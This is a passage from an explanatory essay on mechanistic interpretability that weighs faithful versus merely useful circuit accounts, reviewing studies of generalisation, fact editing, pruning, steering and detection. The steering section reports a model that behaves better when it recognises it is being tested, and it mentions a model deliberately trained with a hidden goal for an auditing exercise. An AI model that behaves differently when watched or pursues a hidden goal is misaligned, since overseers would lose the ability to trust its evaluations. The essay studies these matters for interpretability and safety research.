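| Detecting a hidden property | The signal goes with the property wherever people use the detector |
| Understanding | A person can work out from the account what the network would do in various cases, and is usually right |

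None of these requirements mentions the network's mechanism. Experiments have to show whether an account can meet them while being wrong about it.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match its outputs on new kinds of input. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained networks seemed to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it to direct attention in the second.

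One simplification compressed the vectors that determine where the second layer's head attends, keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With as few as four directions, the simplified network agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified network disagreed with it much more often. The compressed vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions necessary for the original to handle harder strings.

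Another simplification made the head attend only to the bracket it already attended to most. This version matched the original on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so someone who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated the accuracy of the real network.

The researchers also compressed heads in larger networks that predicted the next character of Java code. Compression worked worst on a head that helped repeat names from earlier in the code, apparently an induction head. Compressing it preserved 75% of the network's correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages the network wasn't trained on. Deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct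 bracket.

These experiments simplified one head at a time, but whole circuits can fail in the same way, as Drori found with pronouns. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which circuits generalised poorly to adversarial examples, inputs chosen to make them fail. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can unpredictably change which circuit a method finds, and that standard circuits do poorly out of distribution. It claims better results, in both image classifiers and GPT-2, for circuits with a mathematical guarantee of stability.

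A drop in a circuit's score on new inputs is informative only if the circuit scored well to begin with. In experiments described in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers found circuits on one version of a task and tested them on others. Of the 59 circuits found with edge attribution patching, 17 scored below 0.3 even on the version they came from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a model may let people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for current methods.

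### A correct prediction from a wrong mechanism

An account can also predict unfamiliar behaviour correctly while being wrong about what causes it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a network could succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings like "())(", on which the two rules disagree. Some networks accepted these strings and others rejected them.

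Attention patterns on ordinary strings helped predict which rule a network would follow. Some networks had a head that distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. This looks like a check on the nesting, and these networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule.

To test whether these heads did the checking, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks with one type of head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. Networks with another type, which was much more common on ordinary strings, got better at it, so those heads had been interfering. On ordinary strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing the heads only on those strings would have shown little about their effect on the new ones.

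Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour and describing its causes are separate goals, and they argue that prediction is worthwhile even without a true causal account. A forecaster who wrongly thought that low barometer readings caused storms would still make good forecasts, because low readings tend to come before storms. Similarly, the predictions about parentheses rely on a true correlation across the 270 networks, not on the false claim that every such head helps check the nesting.

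This method needs many comparable networks, because such a correlation can't be measured in just one. People who want to predict what a particular language model will do usually don't have hundreds of versions of it. Li and colleagues found a similar correlation in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, but they acknowledge that their experimental conditions may not hold for real-world models.

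### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal accounts do help when the aim is to compare inputs within one model. They wanted to tell the right answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from its wrong ones without being told which were which. For the indirect-object task, their method has three steps:

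1. On ordinary sentences, use distributed alignment search to find where the model stores which name to give, the first or the second.
2. Take the activations there from a new sentence, perhaps with names from another language, and put them into runs on several sentences that the model gets right.
3. Count how often the model gives the name in the position that the new sentence calls for. The more often it does, the more likely its answer to the new sentence is to be right.

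Each method's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With names from another language, the causal method scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. The causal method did best in eight of ten out-of-distribution settings across five tasks. In one of the exceptions, an instruction-following task with longer prompts, it scored 0.860 and the model's confidence scored 0.931.

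Part of the advantage comes from the procedure rather than the choice of activations. Huang and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict right answers from different activations. Probes on the activations that the causal account identified did better than probes on background activations in seven of the ten settings and worse in the other three, though two of those three differences were 0.01 or less.

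The causal method requires fidelity to an intermediate step, because the activations have to carry the position and the model has to use it. But that fidelity wasn't always enough to predict correct answers. Some early-layer activations did almost perfectly on swap tests but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The method is also limited because someone has to run the model on a new sentence before the method can make a prediction.

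### Editing a fact somewhere else

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by editing the weights of one MLP. They chose which layer to edit using causal tracing, which estimates where the model holds the fact. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the encoding of "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Causal tracing restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns:

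tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing effects, which might seem a natural guide to where to edit a fact, barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At the layer ROME normally edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

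The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The high success rate matters more because it means an edit can work at almost any layer, including those where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. When they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, tracing effects helped predict success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one.

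Causal tracing could still be right about where facts are stored. An edit may work at any point between the stored fact and the output, just as closing any valve along a pipe stops water reaching the tap. An account of where a fact is stored can therefore be faithful without helping anyone edit it, and an edit can succeed even if the editor is wrong about where the fact is stored.

More demanding edits may depend more on where they are made. Seth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Phillip Guo and others in which locating a mechanism guided robust editing and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of something). A robust edit has to do more than change the answer to one prompt, so fewer locations may be suitable for it.

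### Pruning, compressing and retraining

Seth and colleagues tested whether circuits with high faithfulness scores are better guides to changing a model. In one experiment, they used different methods to decide which 30% of the attention heads and MLPs to remove from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then measured how much of its accuracy on yes/no questions the model kept.

| Method | Looks for a circuit? | Share of original accuracy kept |
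|---|---|---|
| Taylor | No | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit | Yes | 98.6% |
| EAP-GP | Yes | 92.7% |
| EAP | Yes | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 57.1% |
| Random choice | No | 51.9% |
| CD-T | Yes | 50.2% |

The best circuit method came close to Taylor, a standard pruning method, but EAP-IG did little better than a random choice. Across ten methods, those with higher faithfulness scores in tests that swapped activations tended to keep less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). This figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the relationship changes direction between tasks in the researchers' wider data.

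How well faithfulness predicts usefulness also depends on how the faithfulness test alters the model. The researchers compressed models by storing most weights less precisely, and used each method to choose which parts to protect. Scores from tests that set everything outside the circuit to zero predicted how much accuracy survived, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but scores from tests that swapped activations didn't predict it reliably.

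When models were trained further, training the 30% of weights that a method ranked highest worked no better on average than training a random 30%, with a difference of −0.001 across 16 comparisons. Training only 30% of the weights did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text than training all of them, but a random 30% gave the same protection. Someone who used a circuit account to choose the weights could easily credit the account with a benefit that came from leaving the other 70% of the weights unchanged.

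Seth and colleagues also found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In a test with swapped activations, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. But when the rest of the model was set to zero, the circuit favoured complying with the harmful requests. Someone who kept only this circuit because of its 85% score could have reversed the behaviour they wanted to preserve.

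### Steering and detection

People can steer a network, which means changing its activations while it runs, with almost no account of how it works. Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in tests by subtracting a direction derived from just two prompts. According to Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions for concepts, did no better.

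People can use this result to change how the model behaves even if their account of the direction is false, as long as subtracting the direction has the right effect. To conclude that the model's original score of 0% was misleading, they also need to know that the subtraction made the model less aware of the test and didn't simply make it misbehave. If they are wrong about this, their conclusion about the model's safety is mistaken.

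A detector also doesn't need to describe a mechanism, but it must still detect the property reliably on new kinds of input. The DeepMind team's classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features mostly did no better on such input than other classifiers, so being easier to interpret did not make them more reliable. The team had similarly poor results using autoencoders for unlearning. It now recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

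The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody was looking for. For example, researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. Such a finding can be a useful lead even if the first account of it is wrong, provided someone then tests it.

Marks and colleagues set up a stricter test. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. A plausible but false account would fail this test because the organisers know the answer, whereas it would be harder to catch with an ordinary model, for which nobody does. The DeepMind team lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

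### Do circuit accounts help people?

If understanding is a skill, as Páez argues, researchers can measure it by asking people to predict what a network will do, with and without an account of it. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for circuits. Wang and colleagues did not, and later tests of their circuit by Miller, Zhang and others measured the circuit's outputs rather than readers' predictions.

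The closest evidence concerns a language model's explanations of its own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a study in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of six percentage points to a loss of two, depending on the kind of question.

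This result shows that readers can become much more confident without becoming much better at prediction. The same could happen to researchers who find a circuit account illuminating. The result doesn't transfer directly to circuits, though, because a model's explanation of its own answer may not describe its computation at all.

A good experiment on the indirect-object circuit would compare three groups of people. The first would get the account of the 26 heads, the second would get the same account with the heads' jobs mixed up, and the third would get only example sentences with the network's answers. All three would then predict the network's answers to ordinary sentences and to sentences in which both names occur twice, as well as its answers after ablations. If the mixed-up account helped people as much as the real one, the real account's accuracy about the heads couldn't be what was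 helping them.

### Which uses expose a false account?

As with the no-miracles argument, how much a success reveals about an account depends on how often people would succeed with a false one. Suppose edits work 99% of the time in layers that store a fact and 96% of the time in layers that don't. Someone who thinks a layer is equally likely to be either kind, and then makes a successful edit there, should believe that it stores the fact with a probability of:

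0.99 / (0.99 + 0.96) ≈ 51%

The edit has revealed almost nothing. If the success rates were 90% and 10% instead, the probability would be 90%.

A false account can therefore still be useful for making simple edits or choosing which weights to train, because nearly any choice works. It can also predict behaviour on familiar inputs. The four-direction version of Friedman and colleagues' network looked faithful until they tried new bracket patterns. Unfamiliar inputs are a better test, but Li and colleagues also needed ablation to discover that some heads worked against the rule they seemed to carry out.

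An account can be false and still succeed at a difficult use. Pruning 30% of a model is difficult, since several methods did no better than chance. But success shows only that the model can work without the removed parts. The account could still be completely wrong about what the remaining parts do.

### Is success only a sign of fidelity?

Realists can reply that an account's success at a demanding task matters only as indirect evidence that the account is true. On this view, the account explains because it is true, and its usefulness is a by-product.

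Huang and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Activations that did better on swap tests were generally more useful for identifying right answers. But this relationship disappeared among activations that did almost perfectly on the tests, and some of these activations were much more useful than others. Craver could say the less useful ones were irrelevant to whether the model would answer correctly. That seems right, but it means a good account has to be relevant to someone's question as well as true.

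The reply's claim that all such evidence is indirect is also too strong. Suppose an account implies that swapping the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs will make GPT-2 small answer "John", and the swap has that effect. The account is then faithful to the network in that respect, because fidelity to the intermediate steps includes getting the effects of such swaps right. The successful prediction is indirect evidence only about untested swaps and sentences.

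If an account correctly predicts a network's output without any intervention, this shows directly that the account matches the network's output on that input, but it is only indirect evidence about the mechanism. The heads Li and colleagues describe show how misleading such evidence can be. A pragmatist who wants an account to predict the effects of interventions therefore needs it to be faithful to the mechanism, but one who only wants to change a fact or be warned about unfamiliar inputs may not.
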